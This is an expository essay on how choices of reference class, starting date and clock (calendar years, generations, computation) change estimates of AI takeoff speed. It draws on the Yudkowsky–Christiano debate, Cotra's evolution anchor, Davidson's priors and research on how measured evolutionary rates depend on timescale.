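# Reference Classes for Measuring the Pace of Technological and AI Progress

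## What is being compared, and why the pace matters

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed unit of measurement, so people tend to judge its current or future pace by comparing it with past developments, such as the evolution of animal brains, the industrial revolution or earlier inventions. These comparisons lead to opposite forecasts.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to advance suddenly, while Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, expects gradual progress. Much of their long dispute, which Scott Alexander recounted in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is about which part of the past AI resembles. The argument for a sudden rise compares AI to evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to get from early animals to apes, but only a few million more to get from apes to people who do mathematics and build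 power stations. On this view, AI may also improve rapidly after a long period of slow progress. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that examines this argument, grants that it is intuitively compelling. The rival argument is that AI should improve gradually because other technologies, such as ships, computers and chess programs, mostly improved along steady trends, with each version a little better than the one before.

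### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to judge or forecast it. The base rate is how often something happened in that class. An insurer who wants to know the chance that a particular man will die this year looks up what share of men like him died in earlier years. But the man is fifty, English and has tuberculosis, and each of these facts puts him in a different class with a different death rate. The difficulty that one case belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities, is now called the reference class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866).

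Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates a metaphysical question from a practical one. The metaphysical question is whether a person has a single true probability of dying this year. Hájek says there is no such number, because a probability always holds relative to some description. The practical question is which class a forecaster should use, and Hájek concedes that this question remains. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as the predictions of models and denies that there is any real problem. It adds that even a fixed class does not fix the number, because two mortality tables can disagree. That may be right as philosophy, but a forecaster with a decision to make still has to pick a model. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the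 problem across a large batch of predictions but cannot solve it for any individual case. The arrival of very capable AI is an individual case, so these tools cannot settle which class to use for forecasting it.

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar cases to predict a new one. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about outcomes in similar cases, and argued that people neglect the second even when they have it. They proposed choosing a class of similar cases, finding the spread of outcomes in it, making an intuitive estimate, and then moving that estimate towards the class average, with a larger adjustment when such outcomes are less predictable. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's own example. A team writing a school curriculum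 in Israel guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then estimated from memory that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

The method's accuracy depends on the choice of class. In 2004 consultants used it to check the budget of a planned tram line in Edinburgh, with a base cost of £255 million. Past rail projects implied adding 57 percent for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, which gave £400 million, compared with the promoter's total of about £320 million. Because a tram also runs along streets, the consultants could have grouped it with road projects, for which Flyvbjerg gives an addition of 32 percent. The result would then have been £337 million, and the promoter's figure would have looked nearly right. Rail was surely the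 better class for a tram, and there were plenty of finished rail projects. It is much harder to say which class is better for AI. Flyvbjerg warns that suitable classes are difficult to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast from precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

### Five choices in every comparison

Anyone who compares the pace of AI with the pace of something else makes five choices:

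- a starting point, the date or event from which the history counts;
- a clock, the unit that measures its length, such as years, generations, computation or research effort;
- a measure of ability;
- the intermediate cases to count, meaning the species, machines or products whose ability lies between the two ends of the comparison;
- the class of past cases to which AI supposedly belongs.

Alexander's calculation in Astral Codex Ten shows how much the choice of starting point can change an estimate of AI's pace. He begins evolution's history 500 million years ago and AI's history with the Dartmouth conference, which he dates to 1955. The roughly seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans are 1.4 percent of the evolutionary history. The same share of AI's 67 years, as of 2022, is about one year, so by this estimate AI would pass from chimpanzee level to human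 level in a year. Alexander calls the comparison forced. If AI's history instead begins in 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, the estimate falls to about seven weeks.

It matters whether progress is measured against calendar time or against inputs, because the inputs used each year can change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, assumes that AI will improve without large jumps relative to the computation, research effort and data that go into it, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems start doing AI research, far more research may be done each year, and progress that is steady per unit of effort could look like a jump over calendar time.

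AI is hard to measure against people because it is good at some things and bad at others in a pattern unlike any person's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system which beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general human ability or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Progress can also look like a leap when intermediate cases are left out. Modern humans seem a leap from chimpanzees, but *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species that probably had language but no mathematics, lived in between.

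People also disagree about which reference class to use. In the dispute that Astral Codex Ten describes, Yudkowsky favours precedents such as nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Christiano prefers the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess engines, ships and world economic output. Alexander calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and illustrates it with deliberately absurd arguments that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. Nobody takes the turtle comparison seriously, which suggests that some classes are better than others, but it is harder to choose between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's lists because both are reasonable.

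### Fast is different from abrupt

Takeoff is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Discussions of takeoff have often confused speed with abruptness. Suppose an AI system's score on some test runs 1, 10, 100, 1,000 in successive years. This growth is extremely fast, but if the pattern holds, anyone who has noticed it can correctly forecast 10,000 for the fifth year. Now suppose another score runs 100, 101, 102, 103 and then 150. It has risen by only half over the whole period, but its last step equals 47 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first series is smooth, meaning that each result lies near what the earlier trend predicted, while the second contains a discontinuity, a step far above the trend.

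The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff have added to the confusion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries and a fast one lasting minutes to days. Christiano used "slow" for a takeoff with a gradual run-up. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that such a takeoff could well finish sooner in calendar time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any break in the curve.

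### Three definitions of abruptness

The most direct way to define a jump is by its distance above an extrapolated trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Computer chess ratings, for example, jumped by slightly more than five years of progress in 2007. Measuring in years makes it possible to compare advances in ships and chess programs, which have no other unit in common. Kahneman and Tversky had similarly recommended comparing development projects by percentage of cost overrun, because their costs are harder to compare directly.

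The definition leaves room for judgment because someone has to choose the curve. In the tenfold series, a straight line through 100 and 1,000 rises by 900 a year, so the next step, of 9,000, counts as ten years of progress at once. An exponential curve through the same two points makes that step one year of progress, so there is no jump. The definition also has trouble with measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts sets such cases aside. It argues that an important first step would also show up in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

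Christiano's test avoids the choice of curve by looking only at world economic output, which currently doubles about every 25 years. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be obvious. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied a general version of the test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. He looked for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over an interval four times as long. Only two periods appeared to qualify: 4,000 to 3,000 BC and, on very sparse data, 10,000 to 4,000 BC. The test therefore counts a doubling that took a thousand years as abrupt, but not the industrial revolution.

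The test can also count a change as slow when it would feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can do anything people can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, and AI output starts at 1.39, the two are equal after four years and the total has more than doubled, from 101 to 225. In the fifth year it doubles again, to 454. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, though AI has gone from about 1 percent of the world economy to about three quarters of it in five years. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output, and total output has grown by only about a quarter in the four years before. That takeoff fails the test. Yet AI output followed an exponential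 trend throughout, so its growth was not abrupt by the extrapolation definition.

A third definition, the closest to Yudkowsky's concern, is practical and calls a change abrupt if nobody had time to prepare for it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Economic figures might give no better warning because, as Yudkowsky argues, regulators can hold back products such as self-driving cars while the underlying systems keep improving. Christiano asks Yudkowsky to name the measurable effects he cares about, such as jobs or revenue, and says he will forecast gradual change in those too. This request is fair, but it does not fully address the concern, because a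 forecaster may predict a model's error rate years ahead and still not know at which error rate the model becomes able to design a weapon.

Whether progress is abrupt in this practical sense depends on how quickly people can respond as well as how quickly machines improve. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Davidson's takeoff, though smooth, would take about as long.

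### What depends on the answer

The pace of AI progress matters chiefly because it affects how much warning people get. If AI improves smoothly, weaker systems will come before dangerous ones, so researchers can test the weaker ones and learn from their failures, and governments can see what is coming. If it improves abruptly, informed people may still think transformative AI is decades away shortly before it appears, and safety methods will have to work the first time, without trials on similar systems. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the more gradual a takeoff someone expects, the less they should try to settle every technical detail in advance, and the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies.

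The pace of progress could also affect how power is distributed. AI Impacts associates a large jump with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to prevail over everyone else. Under gradual progress, competitors would have systems almost as good, and the outcome would depend on many companies and states. Gradual progress is not necessarily safe, however. A commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten finds it potentially more frightening, because the situation would keep changing while people were still carrying out plans made for an earlier stage.

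## Where evolution and AI are taken to begin

Scott Alexander's estimate that AI would need about a year to get from chimpanzee level to human level comes from a simple proportion:

AI time = evolutionary gap ÷ length of evolution × length of AI history

His figures of 7 million, 500 million and 67 years give 0.94 years, or about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI as clever as a chimpanzee probably could not double world output. If human-level AI followed within a year, there would be no time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, and the takeoff would count as fast.

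### Different starting points

The table below changes only the two starting points. It keeps the gap at 7 million years, although species of intermediate ability lived during that time.

| Start of evolution's history | Length of evolution | AI time, counting from 1955 to 2022 | AI time, counting from 2012 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | about 4 billion years | 43 days | 6 days |
| First neurons | 600 million years | 9 months | 43 days |
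| Cambrian period | 500 million years | 11 months | 51 days |
| Early primates | 65 million years | 7 years | 13 months |

The longest estimate in the table is about 400 times the shortest, and every estimate uses the same fact about apes and humans. The choice of starting point could also reverse the result of Christiano's test, because seven years between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would leave time for a four-year doubling.

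Each of these starting points is defensible. Natural selection has operated since life began, so a measure of how long it took to produce a human mind should arguably count all four billion years. But for most of that time there were only microbes, with no nervous systems to improve, which is a reason to start with the first neurons instead. Another possible start is the Cambrian, when animals with a left and a right side, the group that includes insects, fish and people, became common as fossils. Starting with the early primates suits someone who thinks AI began with a lot already developed. The researchers of 1955 had computers, logic and mathematics, so it is not obvious that their programs are comparable to early animals such as Cambrian worms.

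For AI, 1955 is the year of the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The workshop took place in 1956, and using that date shortens Alexander's answer by five days. The argument for starting in 2012 is that current systems descend from the neural networks that began to succeed then, whereas much of the earlier work relied on rules that people wrote by hand. But research on neural networks also dates back to the 1950s.

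People who agree on a starting event may still disagree about its date. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran to earliest Cambrian* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares three timescales for early animals. One puts the first animals in the Tonian or Cryogenian period, more than 635 million years ago. Another, which the paper uses for its main results, puts them in the early to middle part of the next period, the Ediacaran, and the latest puts them at 565 million years ago. Fossils of two-sided animals begin abruptly about 539 million years ago, and biologists still argue over whether these animals were new then or had only become easier to fossilise. The dispute over dates changes Alexander's conversion only a little, far less than the choice of event does. A start 565 million years ago gives ten months, and a start 720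 million years ago, at the boundary between the Tonian and the Cryogenian, gives eight.

The ends of the two histories do not match either. Evolution's history ends with humans, but AI's ends in 2022 only because Alexander was writing then. The proper total for AI would be the time from 1955 to human-level AI, which nobody knew. If human-level AI arrived in 2042, the total would be 87 years and the last step would take about 15 months.

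### Ten thousand years as a month or an hour

Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that humans took the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. He said the equivalent interval for AI might be "a month", or "possibly an hour".

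He gave no starting point for evolution, but one can be calculated from his figures. If 10,000 years of human history equal one month out of 67 years of AI, evolution began about 8 million years ago, roughly when the human and chimpanzee lines separated. If they equal one hour, it began about 6 billion years ago, well before the Earth formed. By the same formula, 10,000 years equal 12 hours if evolution began in the Cambrian and about 90 minutes if it began at the origin of life. The hour is therefore not far from what a very early start would give, while the month is some 60 times longer than the Cambrian figure.

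Yudkowsky probably meant both as figures of speech, and he said that it makes little difference which is right. His argument is about feedback. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 further neutrons on average, but grows without limit if each releases 1.001. He thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold. That is a reason to expect abrupt progress, and it doesn't require converting from evolutionary time.

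### Clocks other than the calendar

All of these conversions count in years, but the amount of evolution or research in a year can vary greatly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the rule that the density of transistors on a chip doubled every year and a half, in an example that Astral Codex Ten retells. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would experience as much time in 20.9 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. It would be odd to expect them to still need a year and a half for the next doubling. If a doubling takes a fixed amount of thinking, they would need 47 seconds, although Alexander adds that other limits would take over long before that.

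Generations are a natural unit of time for evolution, since natural selection works through births and deaths. Suppose a generation lasted 25 years in the human line after it split from chimpanzees, and one year among all earlier ancestors back to the Cambrian. The last 7 million years then make up 1.4 percent of the years but only 0.06 percent of the generations, or 280,000 out of about 493 million. The same 0.06 percent of AI's 67 years is two weeks. But it is unclear what a generation of AI would be. If it means a major new model, there have been perhaps a few dozen, and 0.06 percent of a few dozen is a small fraction of one model. Counting generations is also of little use for recent human history. Yudkowsky notes that people got from hand axes to nuclear plants partly through new ways of thinking that required no change in the brain, and so could spread much faster than genetic change.

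Biologists could count genetic change itself, but Guo and colleagues found that it accumulated about 60 times as fast in the fastest branch of the early animal family tree as in the slowest. Differences in the genetic rate accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in how fast anatomy and other visible traits evolved.

For AI the obvious alternatives are research effort and computation, and both have grown so fast that most of the total is recent. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) takes the growth in published papers, about 11 percent a year, as a guide to the growth of AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says the computation used to train leading models grows 3.6 times a year. It adds that better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective every year, for a combined growth of 10.7 times. If a total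 grows by a factor g each year, its latest 1.4 percent accumulated over −ln(0.986) ÷ ln(g) years. Applying this formula to these growth rates gives new answers to Alexander's question, with the Cambrian start unchanged.

| Clock for AI's history | Yearly growth of the total | Time equal to the last 7 million years of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | none assumed | 11 months |
| Research effort | 11 percent | 7 weeks |
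| Computation | 3.6 times | 4 days |
| Computation, allowing for better algorithms | 10.7 times | 2 days |

This table is not a good reason to believe that AI will go from chimpanzee to human level in two days. It keeps evolution's share at 1.4 percent throughout, but if evolution is measured by computation, that share depends on how much computing animal brains have done.

### The evolution anchor

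The best-known estimate of that quantity comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to predict when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the necessary computation in six ways. One of them, the evolution anchor, uses the computation that all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

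Her calculation multiplies the time since neurons appeared, around 600 million years or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation performed per second. About 10²¹ nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any moment, and she assumed that each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, or 10²⁵ in total. The seven billion people alive when she wrote performed nearly as much, but people did not exist for almost all of the period, so she used the nematodes' figure as the total for all animals. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so her estimate for evolution is some 300,000 trillion times as large.

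Cotra used the same computation per second for the whole period, so her estimate doesn't change evolution's side of the conversion. Seven million years are 1.2 percent of 600 million and contain 1.2 percent of the computation. The four days in the table would become a little over three.

Cotra doubted that evolution was the best guide and said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought engineers could do better than natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer signals of success. On the other hand, she had left out whatever simpler cells did before neurons existed. She used the anchor mainly as a cautious upper figure and gave it 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

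Later reviewers mostly asked what else a rerun of evolution would need. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that she had counted the brains but not the cost of simulating the world they lived in. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms and listed what each would do to the total:

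- Sempere's own figures for the environment start at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and run to 4 × 10²⁹ or more, which is too little to change 10⁴¹.
- Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰.
- Ege Erdil, another critic, converted the sunlight that reached the Earth into computation at the highest efficiency physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵.
- Ahuja and Schmidt repeated his calculation with the efficiency of the human body or the human brain, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰.
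- A correction for the fact that only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to do the sum could add up to six powers of ten.

The lowest and highest of these totals are almost twenty powers of ten apart. Much of the spread arises because some people estimate what evolution used, while others estimate what engineers would need to imitate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest simulated world in which intelligence might evolve, and gave up. They decided that any answer would be speculation about what evolution might have needed, no longer based on what happened.

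*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, makes a more basic objection. It argues that the number is meaningless because more than 90 percent of the computation in the anchor is in nematodes, and what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. In Cotra's defence, a blind search has to include its failures, and natural selection could not pick out in advance the worms that would have clever descendants. This supports using the anchor to measure how much computation a search takes, but not to measure the pace of evolution in the human line, because most of the computation happens in animals whose descendants are still worms.

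Cotra's overall forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers implausibly late. The largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. The evolution anchor did not make the forecast late, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Davidson's later model, which builds on hers, had a median date of 2043, but gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. Using computation to measure the pace of progress raises the same difficulty, because a FLOP achieves far more in 2026 than it did in 2020.

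### Start dates and trials in Davidson's forecast

Davidson's 2021 report is the most careful study of how the choice of start date and clock affects a forecast. It uses evolution only as one guide to how much computation AGI might need, and does not convert evolutionary time into AI time. Davidson asks what someone should believe about the arrival of AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that the effort had not yet succeeded. He treats each unit of effort as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

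The simplest way to do this is a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). There were 64 years without AGI between 1956 and 2020, so under this rule the chance of AGI was 1/66 for the following year and 20 percent by 2036. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

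Davidson therefore replaced the 50 percent with a lower figure, 1/N, drawn from several reference classes. One class consisted of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He found 11 examples of successful research efforts, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Other classes were technologies that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. He settled on about 1/300 for the first year, and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). With N = 300 and 64 failures, the chance is 1/364 for the next year and 4.2 percent over the 16 years to 2036.

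The number of failures depends on when the trials began, and Davidson tried five dates.

| Start | Reason for starting there | AGI by 2036, if the first-year chance is 1/100 | AGI by 2036, if it is 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain becomes affordable | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | AI research begins | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | Philosophers try to express reasoning in symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% |
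| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Starting in 5000 BC adds almost 7,000 failures, which outweigh any prior belief about how hard the problem is. Davidson called that result misleading, because technology advanced so slowly in the ancient world that a year then barely counted as a trial. He tried weighting each year by world population, by economic growth, and by growth in French income per person as a stand-in for technological progress. These weightings reduced the millennia before 1956 to 168, 220 and 139 trials respectively. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the forecast rose from 0.22 percent to around 3 percent, not far below the 4.2 percent for a 1956 start.

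A better clock removed most of the effect of the starting point. A clock that counted changes in nervous systems might do the same for evolution. The three billion years of microbes would add almost nothing, so it would hardly matter whether someone began with the first cell or the first neuron. Nobody has built such a clock, and anyone who did would have to decide which changes to count.

The forecast depends on the choice of clock, however. When Davidson defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in all the research effort so far, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent. When he defined it as a 1 percent increase in the computation behind the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15 percent, partly because a later start made more sense under that definition. Effort and computation were both growing quickly, so more trials would fit into the coming years. Combining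 the definitions, he arrived at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. These forecasts are out of date because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, and by 2026 there is a great deal of it.

### Why the speeds would need a fixed ratio

Davidson argued that, for each of his clocks, every unit plausibly brings a similar chance of success. No such argument supports Alexander's proportion, which is presumably why he called it forced.

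This kind of proportional reasoning sometimes works. If a walker and a cyclist follow the same road, and the cyclist is always four times as fast, a hill that takes up a tenth of the walker's travel time will also take up a tenth of the cyclist's. The inference fails if the cyclist is six times as fast on the flat but only twice as fast uphill, or takes another road. The walker's times alone are not enough to work out how long the cyclist will spend on the hill.

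If evolution is taken to begin in the Cambrian and AI in 1955, a year of AI research corresponds to about 7.5 million years of evolution. The two histories do not match at intermediate points, because some abilities that came last in evolution came early in AI. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 25 years before Alexander wrote, which on his scale corresponds to nearly 190 million years ago, in the Jurassic. No Jurassic animal could play chess, but any small mammal of the time could find its way through undergrowth far better than a robot of 1997. Yudkowsky makes much the same observation, that primates were not already writing computer code when they began to think deeply.

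There might still be some resource that any process needs in similar amounts to gain a given ability. Computation is the most promising candidate, but Cotra's own figures count against it. By her estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and the age of 32, and the evolution of that brain took 10⁴¹. Both processes end with a capable adult, but evolution used about 10¹⁷ times as much computation. The child starts with what evolution has already built. AI researchers start with some of it too, in the form of human writing, mathematics and knowledge of the brain, but nobody knows how much of evolution's work that lets them skip.

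## Rates measured over short and long periods

Alexander's proportion compares shares of two histories. A more direct approach is to compare how much something changed per year in each. But long-term rates of evolution come from fossils thousands or millions of years apart, while rates for modern technology usually come from a few years or decades. Biologists have known since the 1980s that a measured rate depends heavily on the length of the period, so comparing a rate over ten years with a rate over ten million means little.

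### Darwins and haldanes

In 1949 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for the speed of evolution, the darwin. A trait that grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years changes at a rate of one darwin. If the trait measures x₁ at the start and x₂ at the end, and t is the time between them in millions of years, then

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| ÷ t

Because the darwin uses logarithms, it measures proportional change, so a mouse and an elephant that each grow by 10 percent have changed equally. It works just as well for artifacts such as clay pots. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins over periods of 5 to 14 million years. At that rate, a trait would grow by about half in ten million years. A later unit, the haldane, measures change in standard deviations per generation, where the standard deviation describes how much individuals in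 a population differ.

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported in 1983 that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval lengthens. In his 2001 paper, *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, studies of recent change over 10 to 100 generations gave rates of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 haldanes, while fossil studies over 100 to a million generations gave rates from 0.01 down to a millionth of a haldane. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in changes to DNA and in the formation of new species.

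Harmon and colleagues doubt that evolution has been speeding up and is now at its fastest, because fossils from the distant past also give high rates when they lie close together in time.

### Change that reverses

Evolution often changes direction, so increases and decreases in a trait cancel over a long interval. The table below shows three imaginary traits that each typically change by 0.001 log units, or about 0.1 percent, from one year to the next.

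| How the trait changes | Rate over 1 year | Rate over 100 years | Rate over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same direction | 1,000 darwins | 1,000 darwins | 1,000 darwins |
| In a random direction each year | 1,000 darwins | 100 darwins | 10 darwins |
| Up and down around a fixed size | 1,000 darwins | 10 darwins | 0.1 darwins |

All three traits change equally fast from year to year, but over 10,000 years one of them appears to evolve ten thousand times as fast as another. When the logarithm of the rate is plotted against the logarithm of the interval, their rates form straight lines with slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1. Gingerich used these slopes to distinguish kinds of change. He tested them on another biologist's experiment, in which mice were bred for 23 generations. Lines bred for large or small size gave slopes of −0.24 and −0.15, fairly close to the slope for steady change,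 while lines bred without selection gave −0.84. His collection of fossil rates had a slope of −1.02, almost exactly that of a trait that fluctuates around a fixed size.

Gingerich thinks this happens because body size has limits. The smallest living mammal, a shrew, weighs about 3 grams, and the largest, the blue whale, about 100 tonnes. These sizes are some 100 standard deviations apart. He thinks evolution commonly moves a species a tenth of a standard deviation in one generation, so the full range is 1,000 steps, and a species that starts in the middle is 500 steps from either end. Since the distance covered by random steps grows with the square root of time, mammals could have spread over the whole range in about (500 ÷ 1.96)², or 65,000, generations. They have had about ten million generations, so for more than 99 percent of that time they could not spread any further. Their low long-term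 rates reflect these limits more than slow evolution.

*Fluctuating selection*, a 2010 review, offers a related explanation. The amount of change between two dates is nearly the same however far apart they are, up to about ten million generations. The review attributes this to natural selection, which keeps pulling each trait back towards a best value that moves very slowly.

### Error divided by a short time

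Measurement and sampling errors can also produce a high rate over a short interval. Rulers have finite precision, a jellyfish has no exact width, and a few specimens may not represent their species well. These errors do not grow with the time between two measurements, but the calculation divides them by that time. An error of 0.1 log units, or about 10 percent, adds 10,000 darwins to a rate measured over ten years (0.00001 million years), but only 0.1 darwins to a rate measured over a million years.

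Measurement error can badly distort a rate measured over a short period, as Haldane's horses illustrate. At a true rate of 0.04 darwins, a trait changes by 0.4 log units in ten million years, so an error of 0.1 log units moves the measured rate only to 0.03 or 0.05 darwins. In ten years, the same trait changes by less than a millionth of a log unit. The error is then 250,000 times as large as the real change, and a biologist would report a rate of about 10,000 darwins.

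O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that error of this kind produces nearly all of the pattern Gingerich found. They describe an observed rate as the sum of three parts:

observed rate = h/t + mt + b

The first part is a fixed error h divided by the time t. The constant b is a true rate that is the same over all intervals, and mt lets the true rate rise or fall linearly with the length of the interval. They fitted this formula to five datasets: two on body size, and one each on mitochondrial DNA, the formation of species and recent extinctions. In all five, the best fit included a positive h, and h/t made up much of the rate over short intervals. For comparison, they simulated 25,000 family trees of species, all error-free and branching at the same true rate. The rates in these trees did not fall with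 time.

In their most striking test, they kept every time interval but paired it with an amount of change taken at random from elsewhere in the same dataset, which destroys any real connection between time and change. The change in some water fleas over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. They shuffled each dataset 100 times, fitted the formula to the shuffled data, and checked how well it predicted the real rates. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 comparisons of body size, the formula explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the real rates when fitted to the real data and an average of 85.6 percent when fitted to the shuffled data. For DNA, the formula predicted the real rates noticeably worse when fitted to shuffled data than to real data, but still fairly well.

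O'Meara and Beaulieu conclude that the apparent speeding up of evolution over short intervals is a statistical illusion, though some real signal may emerge over the longest intervals. They consider the usual graph of rate against time practically uninformative, even with corrections, and they don't trust their own formula to recover the true trend from such noisy data. They recommend comparing equal intervals instead. A study of bird extinctions that used only 100-year windows did not find the highest rate in the present.

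The shuffling test is convincing evidence that the amount of change hardly depends on the interval, but weaker evidence that error is the reason. Shuffling would make just as little difference if biologists measured every animal perfectly and body sizes really fluctuated around a fixed value, and the formula would put those fluctuations into h. O'Meara and Beaulieu also looked for noise directly. They found that among body-size comparisons over exactly the same interval, the rates typically varied by 59 percent of their average, but they acknowledge that this figure does not separate error from natural variation.

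De Lisle and Svensson (2025) come closest to a published reply in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, which treats measurement error as one of several contributors. They note that because a rate is change divided by time, the slope of log rate against log time always equals the slope of log change against log time, minus one. If change is unrelated to time, the slope for rate is −1. The rate can rise with the interval only if doubling the time more than doubles the change, which they think seldom lasts long in nature. Rates also fell as the interval grew in their simulations of random drift and of selection towards a fixed optimum, which had constant processes and no measurement error.

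One of their six datasets contains 302 changes within a single generation, mostly in fish under heavy fishing. These changes cannot be evolution from one generation to the next, yet their rates were also lower over longer intervals, with a slope statistically indistinguishable from −1. Across the six datasets, the spread of the time intervals accounted for 99.5 percent of the differences in how rate varied with time, but only 39 percent when the body-size data were excluded. De Lisle and Svensson advise biologists to plot the change itself against time, which avoids dividing by time.

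These papers disagree about how much of the pattern is error and how much is real fluctuation. Either way, the interval has a large effect on the rate, so any comparison of rates, including one with technology, has to use the same interval for both things.

### Pots, arrowheads and animals

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in human-made objects with 503 rates for the bodies of wild and fossil animals. The objects, taken from the archaeological literature, included stone and metal points for weapons, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and houses. Each object rate described one dimension, such as the length of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall. Perreault left out animal populations that were kept in laboratories or had been disturbed by people.

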